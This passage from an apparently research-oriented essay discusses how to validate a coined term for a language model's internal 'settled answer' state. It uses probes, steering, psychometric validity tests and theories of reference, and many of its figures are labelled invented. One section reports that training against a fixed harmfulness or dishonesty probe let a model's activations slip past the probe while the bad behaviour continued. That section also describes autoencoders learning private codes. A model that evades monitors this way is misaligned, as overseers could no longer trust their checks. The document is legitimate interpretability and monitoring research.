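Injection puts a model in a condition it never meets in ordinary use. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested self-knowledge without it. For pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical detail, they measured how much more probable a model found one sentence than the other:

*log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)*.

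Researchers asked a model which of two sentences was better English. If a model can consult its own knowledge of grammar, its answers should match the probabilities it assigns to those sentences more closely than they match another model's probabilities.

A model's answers might also match its own probabilities best simply because other models are less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu therefore included near twins, such as two copies of one model trained from different random starting points. Across 21 open models, a model's answers predicted a near twin's probabilities about as well as its own. The answers were mostly right, so the models could interpret the question, but they apparently worked out the grammar afresh, without using whatever produced their probabilities. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

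This result is a warning that a model's correct answer about itself can come from general knowledge. It is weaker evidence about velk, because knowledge of grammar is a lasting ability and velk is a passing condition of one computation. The 21 models, like most of the others in these experiments, are also much less capable than the best current ones.

The design would suit velk well. Researchers could teach the word to two nearly identical models, give both the same passages, and pick out those where resampling shows that one model has settled and the other hasn't. Suppose the model that has settled writes "velk" in 70 of 100 such passages, and the other model in 20. Because both read the same text, its appearance can't easily explain the gap. If each wrote "velk" in about 45, the word would probably describe the passage.

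### What "velk" would have to do

Suppose researchers have taught a model to write "velk" and run an injection test on passages where the answer is still open, with these invented results. The model writes "velk" in 30 of 100 trials with the velk direction added, in 27 of 100 with an unrelated direction of the same size added, and in 4 of 100 with nothing added.

The model wrote "velk" almost as often when the unrelated direction was injected as when the velk direction was. The difference is 3 percentage points, give or take about 13. If a colleague injected one of the two at random and the model wrote "velk", the chance that it was the velk direction would be 30 in 57, or 53%. Someone who ran only the first and last conditions would miss this, because the difference between those is 26 points, give or take about 10, and false alarms are rare. The word indicates a disturbance and might be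 worth keeping for that purpose, but it isn't a name for having settled on an answer.

More conditions would make the two possibilities easier to tell apart. The table shows how many times in 100 trials the model might write "velk" if the word reported a disturbance, and how many if it reported the state. These figures are also made up.

| Condition | Reports a disturbance | Reports the state |
|---|---|---|
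| Open answer, nothing changed | 4 | 4 |
| Open answer, velk direction added | 30 | 62 |
| Open answer, unrelated direction added | 27 | 5 |
| Open answer, prompt insists that the matter is closed | 25 | 7 |
| Settled answer, nothing changed | 4 | 66 |
| Settled answer, velk direction removed | 26 | 9 |

The last two rows are the most useful because they distinguish a word for the state from a word for disturbances. When a model has settled naturally, nothing has disturbed it, so it should use "velk" but would not use a word for disturbances. Removing the direction disturbs the model, so it should make a word for disturbances more common and a word for the state rarer.

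Velk also differs from "bread" in what makes a report accurate. Once researchers have injected "bread", the correct report is "bread". Adding the velk direction may not settle the answer in a particular passage, so researchers have to resample from the steered passage to check. If the answer is still open, the model is right not to write "velk".

The injection could also produce the word directly, as in the "love" example, if the velk direction raises the probability of the token "velk". Zou and colleagues' shuffled labels can avoid this problem. Researchers could ask the model whether it is in velk, with "A" for yes and "B" for no in half the trials and the reverse in the other half. An injection that only made the word "velk" more likely wouldn't help the model choose the right letter. Researchers should also ask the model whether the author of an unrelated passage is in velk. If adding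 the direction makes the model say yes to that as well, the model has a bias towards yes.

A model could produce every result in the right-hand column and still fail to meet Lindsey's fourth criterion. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size. The rule would be accurate but wouldn't represent anything about its own state. A model that wrote "velk" whenever a projection passed some threshold would be much the same, though its reports would still be useful and the word would still be tied to the state.

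To look for something more, researchers could search for parts of the model that affect the report but not the state, much as Zou and colleagues found their gate heads. Switching those parts off should stop the model from writing "velk", but a late hint should remain as unlikely as before to change its answer. That would show that reporting velk and being in velk are separate processes, although the reporting process could still be a simple threshold.

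## Ruling out other states the word might name

Probing and steering can both work even when a name describes only part of what a direction responds to. A 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong found this with an "evil" direction it computed for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Evil text had high projections on the direction, and adding the direction made the model's answers evil, with a judge model scoring them 92.89 out of 100 on average. But answers full of dread had similarly high projections, although the judge scored them only 18.71 for evil.

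### "Evil" or dread

The direction was a *persona vector*, a difference in means for a character trait. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers write five pairs of standing instructions, with one instruction in each pair telling the model to show the trait and the other telling it not to. They ask the same 20 questions under each of the ten instructions, average the activations over each of the 200 answers, and take the difference between the averages for the two kinds of instruction. A judge model then scores new answers for the trait from 0 to 100.

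The LessWrong researchers did this for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They then used neologism learning to train a new word on text the model wrote while they steered it with the evil direction. When they asked the model what the word meant, its replies centred on dread, with only a hint of evil. Answers written with the word still scored 80.21 for evil. A word trained on the original prompted answers did not shift towards dread in this way.

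Next, they asked the unmodified model to be dreadful but not evil. When giving advice on becoming powerful, it called power "a grim mirage". This is their strongest evidence, because it involves neither the trained word nor steering, which can distort what a model writes. Izawa and colleagues found that strong steering towards a trait quickly makes text incoherent, even when scores on a general knowledge test barely change.

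The results for the other two traits were weaker. The model mostly described the sycophancy word as warmth. Answers that were meant to be warm but not sycophantic scored 55.37 for sycophancy, against 89.13 for steered answers. The model described the hallucination word as mysticism, but the judge's score didn't fall much when the researchers asked for mysticism alone. Those answers often corrected the user and then played along with the falsehood, which the judge counted as hallucination.

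Some readers of the post doubted the new names as well as the old ones. One pointed out that the "evil" training answers sounded like someone playing a villain, whereas people who do evil mostly talk like everyone else. The direction may therefore respond to melodrama, which is common to dread and theatrical evil. This could be tested with evil advice written in flat office prose. The model's synonyms for the sycophancy word included "crush", "smitten" and "head-over-heels", which suggest infatuation more than warmth. Another reader suspected that steering vectors carry much unintended content and that models may describe trained words unfaithfully.

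The findings held when the researchers varied the random seed and the steering strength, but all come from one model with seven billion parameters. They show that a high projection on this direction isn't enough to call a text evil, but not that "dread" is the right name.

Two states can also occur together because one causes the other. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that such training also makes models more sycophantic. That wouldn't make warmth and sycophancy the same state, so researchers need a way to tell whether two words name the same state or two related ones.

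### Two states, three methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a test for this, pointing out that "one cannot define without implying distinctions". Every score reflects both the trait and the method of measuring it. Two questionnaires may agree because they measure the same trait, or because some people tick "yes" to everything. To separate these influences, researchers have to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and look at all the correlations together.

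A 1930s test of "social intelligence" is a classic example of failing to distinguish a new trait from one already measured. Three of its parts, covering memory for faces, sense of humour and recognising mental states, correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another, but at 0.31 to 0.48 with the matching parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. The test gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

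Confidence, meaning the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, is probably the state most easily mistaken for velk. Suppose researchers measure both states at 300 passages, each from a different question, and train a probe for each state. They also record one behaviour for each: how often the answer survives a later correction (velk) and how often the model turns down a free chance to check its answer (confidence). For reports, they record how often the model says it is in velk and what probability it gives for being right. The two probes, two behaviours and two reports make six measures, which give 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 correlations. All the values here are made up.

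| | Velk: probe | Velk: behaviour | Velk: report | Confidence: probe | Confidence: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velk: behaviour | 0.62 | | | | |
| Velk: report | 0.35 | 0.31 | | | |
| Confidence: probe | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.26 | | |
| Confidence: behaviour | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.58 | |
| Confidence: report | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

Campbell and Fiske first ask whether different measures of the same state agree. The correlations are 0.62, 0.35 and 0.31 for velk and 0.58, 0.40 and 0.37 for confidence, so the measures do agree, though the reports agree less well than the others. These correlations should also be higher than those between different states measured in different ways. All six of those are below 0.30, so velk narrowly passes this test too.

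The problem appears when we compare different states measured in the *same* way. The velk probe correlates more strongly with the confidence probe (0.71) than with velk behaviour (0.62) or velk reports, so it doesn't yet separate velk from confidence. The 0.62 alone would have made the probe look successful. The velk reports do worse. Their correlation is 0.66 with the confidence reports but only 0.35 and 0.31 with the other velk measures, and the model may be using "velk" as little more than another word for "sure". Only the behavioural measures separate the two states reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.33.

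Noise could explain part of the probe's failure. Suppose both probes have a reliability of 0.95, but the velk behaviour has a reliability of only 0.60 because each passage had few reruns. Correcting for unreliability raises the probe's agreement with behaviour to 0.62 / √(0.95 × 0.60), or 0.82, and its agreement with the confidence probe only to 0.71 / 0.95, or 0.75. The probe would then pass that comparison, so researchers should measure reliability before concluding that the probe is at fault. Marsh et al. extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to latent correlations, which allow for measurement error.

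The last requirement is that the states relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method is used. Two states have only one relation between them, so there is no pattern to compare. Adding a third, such as inattention to new text, would give nine measures and 36 correlations. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that ought to be unrelated. For velk, one such trait might be the formality of the prose.

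They found that published measures rarely met all these requirements and that scores often depended more on the method than on the trait. So a first failure is no reason to abandon "velk", but it shows which measure needs work.

The test tells us little unless the methods are very different. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) includes a matrix comparing models' scores on a new self-report questionnaire with their scores on a standard personality inventory. Both are questionnaires, so the scores could agree because of how a model tends to answer questionnaires. Also, with only 25 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 could plausibly reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

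Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used more varied measures. They steered Qwen 2.5-7B with vectors for altruism and forgiveness, then recorded its choices in games about money and a judge's ratings of its written answers. Adding the forgiveness vector made the judge rate the model as more forgiving towards a partner who had betrayed it, but the model sent that partner less money, around $30, while writing about cautiously rebuilding confidence. A researcher who relied on the ratings would have named the vector after the way the model talked.

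### Holding confidence fixed

The most direct fix is to change the examples that define the velk direction. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 concepts and treated each concept and its opposite as a unit, because changing the opposite changes the concept's direction. To keep confidence out of the velk direction, researchers need settled and open passages with equal confidence.

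Such passages exist, though they may be scarce. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze described in text and forced it to choose a direction at many points in its reasoning. They defined commitment as the point after which its preferred move never changed again. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When the model gave its preferred move a probability above 0.9, it still had an 8.9% chance of switching later. The model was therefore sometimes highly confident before its choice had settled, although both measures used the same forced answers.

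If velk's questions behaved similarly, researchers would need about 2,250 confident passages to find 200 that were also open. At 20 continuations per passage, they would have to generate 45,000. The matched passages would also be unusual, so researchers would have to check that the new direction still works on ordinary text.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why accuracy can't reveal the problem. Let *T* be 1 if the answer is settled and 0 if not, and let *N* be 1 if the model is confident and 0 if not. Compare two scores:

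*s₁ = T* and *s₂ = T + 0.5N*.

Both scores rank every settled passage above every open one. Under *s₂*, settled passages score at least 1 and open ones at most 0.5. However, only *s₂* changes when confidence alone changes.

Klein found the same thing in real probes for opinions about service in restaurant reviews. Opinions about service and food agreed in 90% of the training reviews. In probes for Qwen2.5-7B that matched the best one in accuracy, the "service" score moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service when only the opinion of the food changed. When the training reviews no longer linked the two opinions, the shift fell to between 2% and 28% for probes close to the best.

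Researchers can also test velk by editing only the rival state. They could change "a surveyor measured the room" to "someone paced out the room", which should make the model less sure of 96 tiles. If resampling shows that the answer is still settled, the velk projection should hardly move. They should compare any shift in the projection with the shift from swapping a few neutral words. Good edits are hard to write, and two judge models accepted only 41% of Klein's food edits as changing the food opinion and nothing else important.

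### Taking confidence out of the direction

A cheaper repair is to compute a confidence direction *c* of length one and subtract its share from the velk direction *v*:

*v′ = v − (v·c)c*.

The result is at right angles to *c*. Klein tried a similar correction on probes that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the rival. Before the correction, changing only the subject's gender moved the score by 22% of the gap between the occupations. The correction reduced this to 7% with no loss of accuracy.

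Subtraction can also change what a direction does. *The Geometry of Yes*, another LessWrong post, tested whether approval-seeking explains why positive emotions make models sycophantic. In Qwen 2.5-32B, steering towards a group of directions for approval-seeking and people-pleasing raised the rate of sycophantic answers from about 20% to about 80%. After the researchers removed the part shared with happiness, love and pride, strong steering with the remainder gave about 18%. The post calls this a reversal, but the rate is only about two points below the baseline, so the safer conclusion for Qwen is that the remainder no longer increased sycophancy. When the researchers instead removed approval-seeking from the positive emotions, the remainder still increased sycophancy.

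The post calls the remainders "pure" only in the sense of linear algebra, and the same caution applies to velk. If being settled normally involves some confidence, subtracting confidence also removes part of velk. The loss is severe when two directions are close. In one of Scherbakov and colleagues' models, the directions for warmth and empathy had a cosine of 0.943, so removing empathy from warmth would leave a vector only a third as long. The two were still distinguishable, because the gap between them was more than twice the estimated error in the directions, but what remained after the subtraction might no longer deserve the name "warmth".

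Leaving the overlap in place also has a drawback. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model with a "nervous" vector that overlapped with one for "careless", and carelessness changed 18% as much as nervousness did. That may be tolerable for controlling a model, but it makes it harder to decide which of two states a word names.

### Finding a case where the predictions differ

Neither repair shows that velk and confidence do different things. To show that, researchers need situations in which one state is present without the other. On an obscure history question, for example, a model might be settled but unsure, picking B in nearly every continuation while putting its chance of being right at 40%. A late hint towards C should easily change the answer if confidence is what keeps the model from changing it, but should usually fail if velk does.

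The table gives made-up results for all four combinations.

| Share of answers that a late hint changes | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 8% | 12% |
| Open | 35% | 48% |

Being settled lowers the rate by 27 points when the model is sure and by 36 when it is unsure. Being sure lowers the rate by only 4 points when the answer is settled and by 13 when it is open. Confidence has some effect, but it can't explain most of what velk is supposed to explain. If the settled but unsure answers had changed 45% of the time, "velk" would look like a new name for confidence, much as "grit" was for conscientiousness.

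This repair is the most informative and the hardest to carry out. Researchers have to say in advance what each state predicts, because a vague rival explanation can be adjusted afterwards to fit any result. The combinations that would tell the states apart may also be rare. When confidence jumps at a single sentence, as it did in much of the reasoning that Scalena and colleagues studied, velk and confidence begin together, and only cases where they don't can distinguish them.

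### Rivals without names

Confidence was an easy rival to think of because people have it too. For a state with no human analogue, the best way to start is to compare the new direction with a large library of existing ones and treat the nearest as rivals. Researchers should also include broad contrasts that run through many concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues found that a general contrast between good and bad accounted for 23% to 25% of the variation among their 1,036 directions, depending on the model. Another broad contrast, between admitting uncertainty and claiming certainty, is an obvious rival for velk.

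Such libraries start from descriptions in ordinary language, so they may miss states it has no word for. The matrix can include any measurable rival, named or not, such as position in the text, uncertainty about the next token and the main directions of variation in the activations.

Researchers can also use the model to find rivals. They could steer it with the velk direction, train a new word on the resulting text, and ask it for synonyms, which is how dread came up. Odd synonyms are worth testing, since "lack" shortened answers, an effect people would probably not have guessed. Each synonym then needs the same test as dread, with text that shows the rival but not velk.

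Outside readers are another good source of alternative explanations, because people who name a direction tend to look for what they named. A commenter on *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* suggested that Qwen might associate the word "human" with honesty and cooperation. If so, steering away from human evaluation could make the model behave worse for reasons unrelated to who does the grading.

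Even a long list of rival states can leave out the one that matters. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found signs that persona vectors are partly entangled with a model's tendency to refuse requests, which comparing evil with dread would not reveal. Campbell and Fiske explain why the list can't be completed. Showing that a measure of one trait overlaps little with measures of two others doesn't reliably tell researchers anything about a fourth trait that nobody measured. Naming a state by pointing to examples has the same limit, known as the qua problem.

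The choice of rivals therefore matters more than their number. Campbell and Fiske remark that social poise is easy to distinguish from an interest in art, but should also be distinguished from leadership. Showing that velk differs from formality would be similarly easy and wouldn't prove much. Velk's coiners should start with the most plausible rivals and list each with its result next to the definition. With the made-up matrix above, the entry for confidence would read "separated by behaviour, not yet by probe or report".

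## Keeping, splitting or dropping the word as models change

All the tests so far tie "velk" to one version of one model. Developers keep replacing models, new people start using the word, and later models may be trained on text about it. Any of these changes can mean that the word no longer matches the state, even though everyone still uses it as before.

### When people pass the word on wrongly

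In Kripke's causal picture, a name keeps its referent as long as each speaker intends to use it as the person they learned it from did. Gareth Evans objected in 1973 that "Madagascar" is a counterexample. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a slightly simplified version of the story. The name first referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but he came to believe that Madagascar was an island. Mapmakers who relied on his book drew a large island off the east coast and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a Portuguese captain reached a real island there and took it for the one on his map. Nobody in the chain meant to change the reference, yet "Madagascar" now names the island.

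Evans proposed that a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. *Evans*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, summarises his example. A young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his town. Fifty years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the old people mistake him for Turnip. The younger residents learn the name from them. After the old people die, "Turnip" names the hermit if nearly everything the younger residents associate with the name comes from him. It can still name the man who left if the old people passed on enough about him.

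Michaelson defends the causal theory by allowing accidental baptisms. If a speaker applies a name to a new thing by accident and people come to use it that way routinely, the slip counts as a baptism. Whether the speaker made a mistake or began a new use can therefore depend on whether people later adopt that use.

Something similar could happen to "velk". Suppose a second team lacks the compute for resampling and uses the model's stated confidence instead. Suppose also that, because this method takes less compute, after two years it underlies, say, 90 of every 100 published findings about "velk". On Evans's account, "velk" would be turning into a name for confidence, even if every paper still quoted the original definition.

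The coiners can detect this by asking current users to label stored passages where the model's confidence was high but its answer was not settled, and others where confidence was low but the answer was settled. If users call the high-confidence passages velk, the word's meaning has shifted. Michaelson's view also gives a reason to check early, while the new use is still a mistake that people can correct.

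### When a reading no longer means the same thing

A model update can change what a probe's reading means. Psychologists have the same worry when they give one questionnaire to two populations. *Measurement invariance* means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in each group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a model in which a score depends on a hidden attribute. For one reading *X* and an amount of velk *ξ*, this comes to

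*X = ν + λξ + noise*,

where *ν* is the reading when velk is absent and *λ* is how much the reading rises for each unit of velk. Metric invariance requires only *λ* to be the same in both groups. Scalar invariance requires *ν* to be the same too, and Lin says that differences in average scores between groups have no clear interpretation without it.

In the made-up example, the average projection on the velk direction was 2.7 for unsettled passages and 5.2 for settled ones, so a threshold of 3.95 lies halfway between them. Suppose an update raises every projection by 1.4. Unsettled passages now average 4.1, and the old threshold classifies most of them as settled. A researcher might announce that the new version settles much earlier, even though only *ν* has changed. AUROC wouldn't reveal the problem, because the probe still ranks passages in the same order.

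Self-reports are probably even harder to compare. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave personality and risk tests to 56 models. A tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option, whatever the question, accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% in people. If a new version writes "velk" more often, researchers should also ask it the opposite question, whether its answer is still open, because a model that says yes to both is agreeing with whatever they ask.

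*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a dispute in which some cross-cultural researchers call strict invariance excessive and others show that ignoring it distorts conclusions. For velk, the right standard depends on the claim. Researchers need a common scale to say that one version is in velk more often than another, but not to say that velk makes hints less effective in both versions.

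### Later versions of the same model

A direction found in a base model often still works in the chat or reasoning model built from it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

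This is less surprising than it sounds, because a 30-degree rotation into a direction where the examples barely vary would, on its own, leave the old probe with cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the groups. In the reasoning models, rotation alone would have left 82–86%, and the probes kept 88–98%. But a probe that transfers well can still have the faults it started with. On a second set of prompts, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that merely sounded harmful. Similarly, a velk probe that really detects confidence might transfer perfectly and still detect confidence rather than velk.

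However, Dingeto (2026) found in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* that probes on small models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The information was still there, since an affine map, which multiplies activations by a matrix and adds a constant, restored the probes in all nine cases. Fitting the map took only unlabelled pairs of old and new activations. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss.

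Refitting a probe helps show what an update has changed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested whether probes could tell which task a prompt had assigned to which name. During post-training, which turns a base model into a finished one, accuracy changed differently for a probe fitted once than for a probe refitted at each stage. If an old velk probe fails on a new version but a refitted one works, the direction has probably moved. If both fail, the state may be gone, or may have become harder to read with that kind of probe.

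Where a probe reads the model's state also matters. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared base models with their finished versions on information about a text's authorship. Probes transferred with little loss at positions within the text. At the position where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the finished version did less well in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. An update could likewise leave velk intact at the end of a reasoning step but make the model worse at reporting it.

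### Models from other families

Activations in unrelated models have different coordinates and often different lengths, so researchers need a map between them. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted rotations on 600 ordinary sentences and used them to transfer probes between six models from four families. For properties of the prompt, such as whether a request was unsafe, difference-in-means probes kept 94–99.5% of their above-chance performance. They also transferred better overall than trained classifiers, which is another reason to attach "velk" to the difference in means.

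Transfer was worse when the label depended on the model's own behaviour. On one such task, predicting whether a model would change its answer to match the user's opinion, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for difference-in-means probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for classifiers. The models often differed in which prompts made them change their answers, with a kappa of only 0.26 on prompts where the user's opinion contradicted their answer. Velk also depends on the model's own behaviour, because a passage that leaves one model settled may leave another undecided. Researchers therefore have to resample with the new model before they can tell whether a transferred probe is wrong.

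Reading a state and changing it also transfer differently. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a matrix *M* in each direction between models A and B, and used

*v_B = M(A→B) v_A* for steering and *w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w_A* for probing.

A steering direction is a change in A's activations, so it has to be mapped from A to B. A probe computes a score from A's activations, so using it on B requires mapping B's activations back to A first. Across twelve combinations of models and concepts, the transferred probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept 44–93% of their effect and did worse than the probe in 11 of the 12 combinations. So a velk probe that works in a new model family doesn't guarantee that steering will work there too.

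Researchers can sometimes find a direction in a new model without starting again from labelled examples. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) averages directions from several models and rebuilds the average in a new model, using that model's activations on a shared set of texts. This would give velk's coiners a candidate direction to test. The new model may also have no such direction. In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026) compared how models' directions for psychological scales relate to each other with how people's scores on those scales correlate. The two patterns matched in larger chat models but hardly at all in the base models.

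A trained-in word has to be trained again for each new model because its embedding only works with the old model's weights. Ordinary words can carry over to another model, as "lack" did when it shortened a second model's answers.

### When the word enters the training text

Once people publish articles about velk, later models will train on them. Such a model can write "I am in velk" just because the articles use those words for a model near the end of its reasoning. If journalists wrongly wrote that velk makes chatbots boastful, the model may use the word when its own text sounds boastful.

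Researchers can test for this by comparing a model trained before publication with one trained after. The newer model will differ in many other ways, so they also need an unpublished word, such as "tusp", for comparison. They teach both models both words with the same procedure and the same kind of examples, labelled by resampling. Then they count how often each model wrongly applies each word to 100 passages that sound finished but are still open.

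| Model | Wrongly writes "velk" | Wrongly writes "tusp" |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 14% | 15% |
| Trained after publication | 41% | 17% |

The newer model handles "tusp" about as well as the older one, so it hasn't simply become worse at judging whether an answer is settled. But its error rate is 24 percentage points higher with "velk" than with "tusp", give or take about 12, and the older model shows no such gap. The newer model most likely learned a misleading idea of "velk" from its training text. If so, researchers could use "tusp" for the model's reports and keep "velk" for their own papers.

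If a model can define "velk" well before anyone has taught it the word, that shows only that it has read about velk. The model may still report the state correctly after training, so the comparison counts errors on passages.

### When training targets the measure

Developers may want a model to report velk accurately or to stop settling so early. If they train on the probe or the reports, they can change the measurement without changing the state.

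*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to lower the scores of probes for harmfulness and dishonesty. When the researchers kept a probe fixed, the model's activations soon moved to the harmless side of its boundary while the unwanted behaviour continued. When they kept updating the probe during training, the behaviour improved, and a new probe could then detect the property about as well as one trained on the original model. This is encouraging, but the researchers needed separate tests of behaviour to tell whether training had improved the behaviour or just lowered the probe's scores.

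Rewards for explanations can go wrong in a similar way. Dingeto rewarded a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English and reconstructs them from the description, for making claims that the reconstruction depended on. The score rose, but the individual claims did no better in an independent check, because the model had mainly merged and rearranged its sentences. On artificial data with known facts, all five standard training runs also produced "private codes", false wording that the reconstructor had learned to rely on. Dependence on that wording fell from 53–89% to 8–23% with an independently trained reconstructor, while true claims remained useful.

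The safeguard for velk is a measure that is never used in training. Suppose the probe flags 84% of settled passages, and developers then penalise high projections in training until the probe flags only 9% (both figures are made up). If resampled continuations still agree as often as before and late hints still fail, the model is settling just as early and the probe no longer detects this. If the continuations now disagree and the hints work, training has changed the state itself.

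### Keeping the word

The coiners should keep "velk" when a new version of the model passes the same checks, even if the direction has rotated or part of their theory was wrong. Hao argues similarly in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that early physicists referred to electrons because, according to current theory, their cloud chambers interacted with electrons. This holds even though those physicists believed that an electron always has a definite position, which quantum mechanics later contradicted.

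Hao therefore wants the description that fixes a term's reference to include both the experimental set-up and the supposed causal role. If it included only the set-up, the word would mean only a procedure, as terms did for Bridgman. For velk, this means repeating the resampling, refitting the direction and running the late-hint test again. If all three agree, a 25-degree rotation doesn't justify a new word. If the new version settles by a different mechanism, the people who coined the word should follow whatever rule they wrote down beforehand.

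### Splitting it

Sometimes one word turns out to cover two things. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), Hartry Field argued in 1973 that "mass", as Newton's followers used it, partially referred to both proper mass and relativistic mass. Proper mass is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass is the proper mass multiplied by

*γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)*,

where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At a tenth of the speed of light the two differ by only 0.5%, so nobody before Einstein had a reason to choose. At 87% of it, relativistic mass is twice as large. Newtonians believed that mass doesn't depend on the observer, which is true of proper mass, and that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass. Nothing in their use of the word favoured one over the other.

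When a word fits two states, Field's view seems more useful than Lewis's 1970 rule that the word names neither. Field's view preserves much of what people had already found out, because claims true of both states stay true and only claims true of just one need rewriting.

Suppose a new model has two candidate directions, and researchers remove each in turn at settled points. The figures are made up.

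| Direction removed | Continuations that agree | Answers that a late hint changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 8% |
| *a* | 61% | 10% |
| *b* | 94% | 38% |

Direction *a* keeps the continuations in agreement, and direction *b* makes hints fail, but velk was defined as a single state that does both. In the older model the two directions may always have been active together. The coiners should now name them separately, perhaps "velk-a" and "velk-b", and recheck their earlier claims. They can keep "The model was in velk at sentence 20" if both directions were active there, but they should change "Velk makes hints fail" to "Velk-b makes hints fail".

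Comparing directions can give an early hint that a word needs splitting. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) computed separate steering vectors for different kinds of cue planted in prompts. The vectors shared a direction only in the model where steering changed behaviour. A single word for whatever those vectors represent might suit that model but mislead people about the others.

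### Dropping it

Chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that this theory couldn't deal with evidence about weights from the 1780s, which suggested that burning materials absorb something, namely oxygen, and give nothing off.

Defining phlogiston as whatever causes burning would easily save the word, but it would then refer to oxygen, and the theory's main claim would no longer matter. Velk's coiners would do the same if they found no suitable internal state and redefined velk as whatever keeps the answer fixed. The word might then refer only to how easy the question is.

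Some uses of a failed theory's words can still refer to something real. The chemist Joseph Priestley collected a gas that he called "dephlogisticated air" (air without phlogiston). Kitcher thought that Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas in the jar, and to nothing when he meant whatever fitted the theory's description. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, goes further and argues that some of the theory's central terms can count as referring. So if "velk" fails, "the velk passages" may still pick out a real set of passages. Researchers should keep the data and call those passages "settled".

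One failed probe isn't enough reason to drop the word, since the layer or the labels may have been wrong. The case for dropping it is much stronger if probes at several layers do no better than probes trained on shuffled labels, or if confidence explains every result that velk was supposed to explain.

Even then, the announcement should describe the evidence. *The Flight to Reference* (Bishop and Stich, 1998) criticises philosophers who decide what exists by choosing a theory of reference. Suppose our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong. Someone who thinks "belief" refers only to what fits that theory concludes that there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who preferred a causal theory of reference, concluded that there probably are. Bishop and Stich object that neither side has shown that its theory of reference supports its conclusion. "No direction passed these four tests" is therefore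 more informative than "velk doesn't exist".

### A record for a coined word

All these decisions depend on what whoever coined the word wrote down at the start. Even the layer number is specific to a model. When Boppana and colleagues applied their probes to a new set of questions, the best layer was 39 in DeepSeek-R1 and 16 in GPT-OSS. The record below combines the earlier examples, and everything in it is made up, including the model.

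| Entry | Record for "velk" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The internal state, if there is one, that keeps the answer fixed at the recorded points and makes late hints less effective |
| Model and version | Model M, version 2.1 |
| Layer and position | Layer 21 of 48, last token of each passage |
| Direction or embedding | Difference in means, scaled to length one and stored with the passages; the model's token for "velk" stored separately |
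| Sample passages | 200 settled and 200 unsettled, matched for length, from 400 questions in arithmetic and law |
| Labelling rule | Ten continuations: settled if at least nine agree, unsettled if six or fewer do, otherwise discarded |
| Threshold | Projection of 3.95, fixed before testing |
| Predictions | Adding the direction makes open answers harder to change; removing it makes settled answers easier to change; after a corrected room width, the model updates the skirting board but not the tiles |
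| Rivals tested | Confidence: separated by behaviour, not yet by probe or report. Inattention to new text: not tested |
| Results: probe | Flags 84 of 100 settled passages and 12 of 100 unsettled ones |
| Results: steering | Adding the direction cuts changed answers from 40% to 15%, against 39% for a random direction; removing it raises them from 6% to 41%; skirting-board test not yet run |
| Results: reports | The model writes "velk" in 30 of 100 trials with the velk direction added and 27 of 100 with an unrelated one |
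| Current use | Researchers may use the word provisionally for this version; the model's own use doesn't count as a report |
| Retest | After any update to the model, and before use in another model |
| Split if | Two directions separately control agreement between continuations and resistance to hints |
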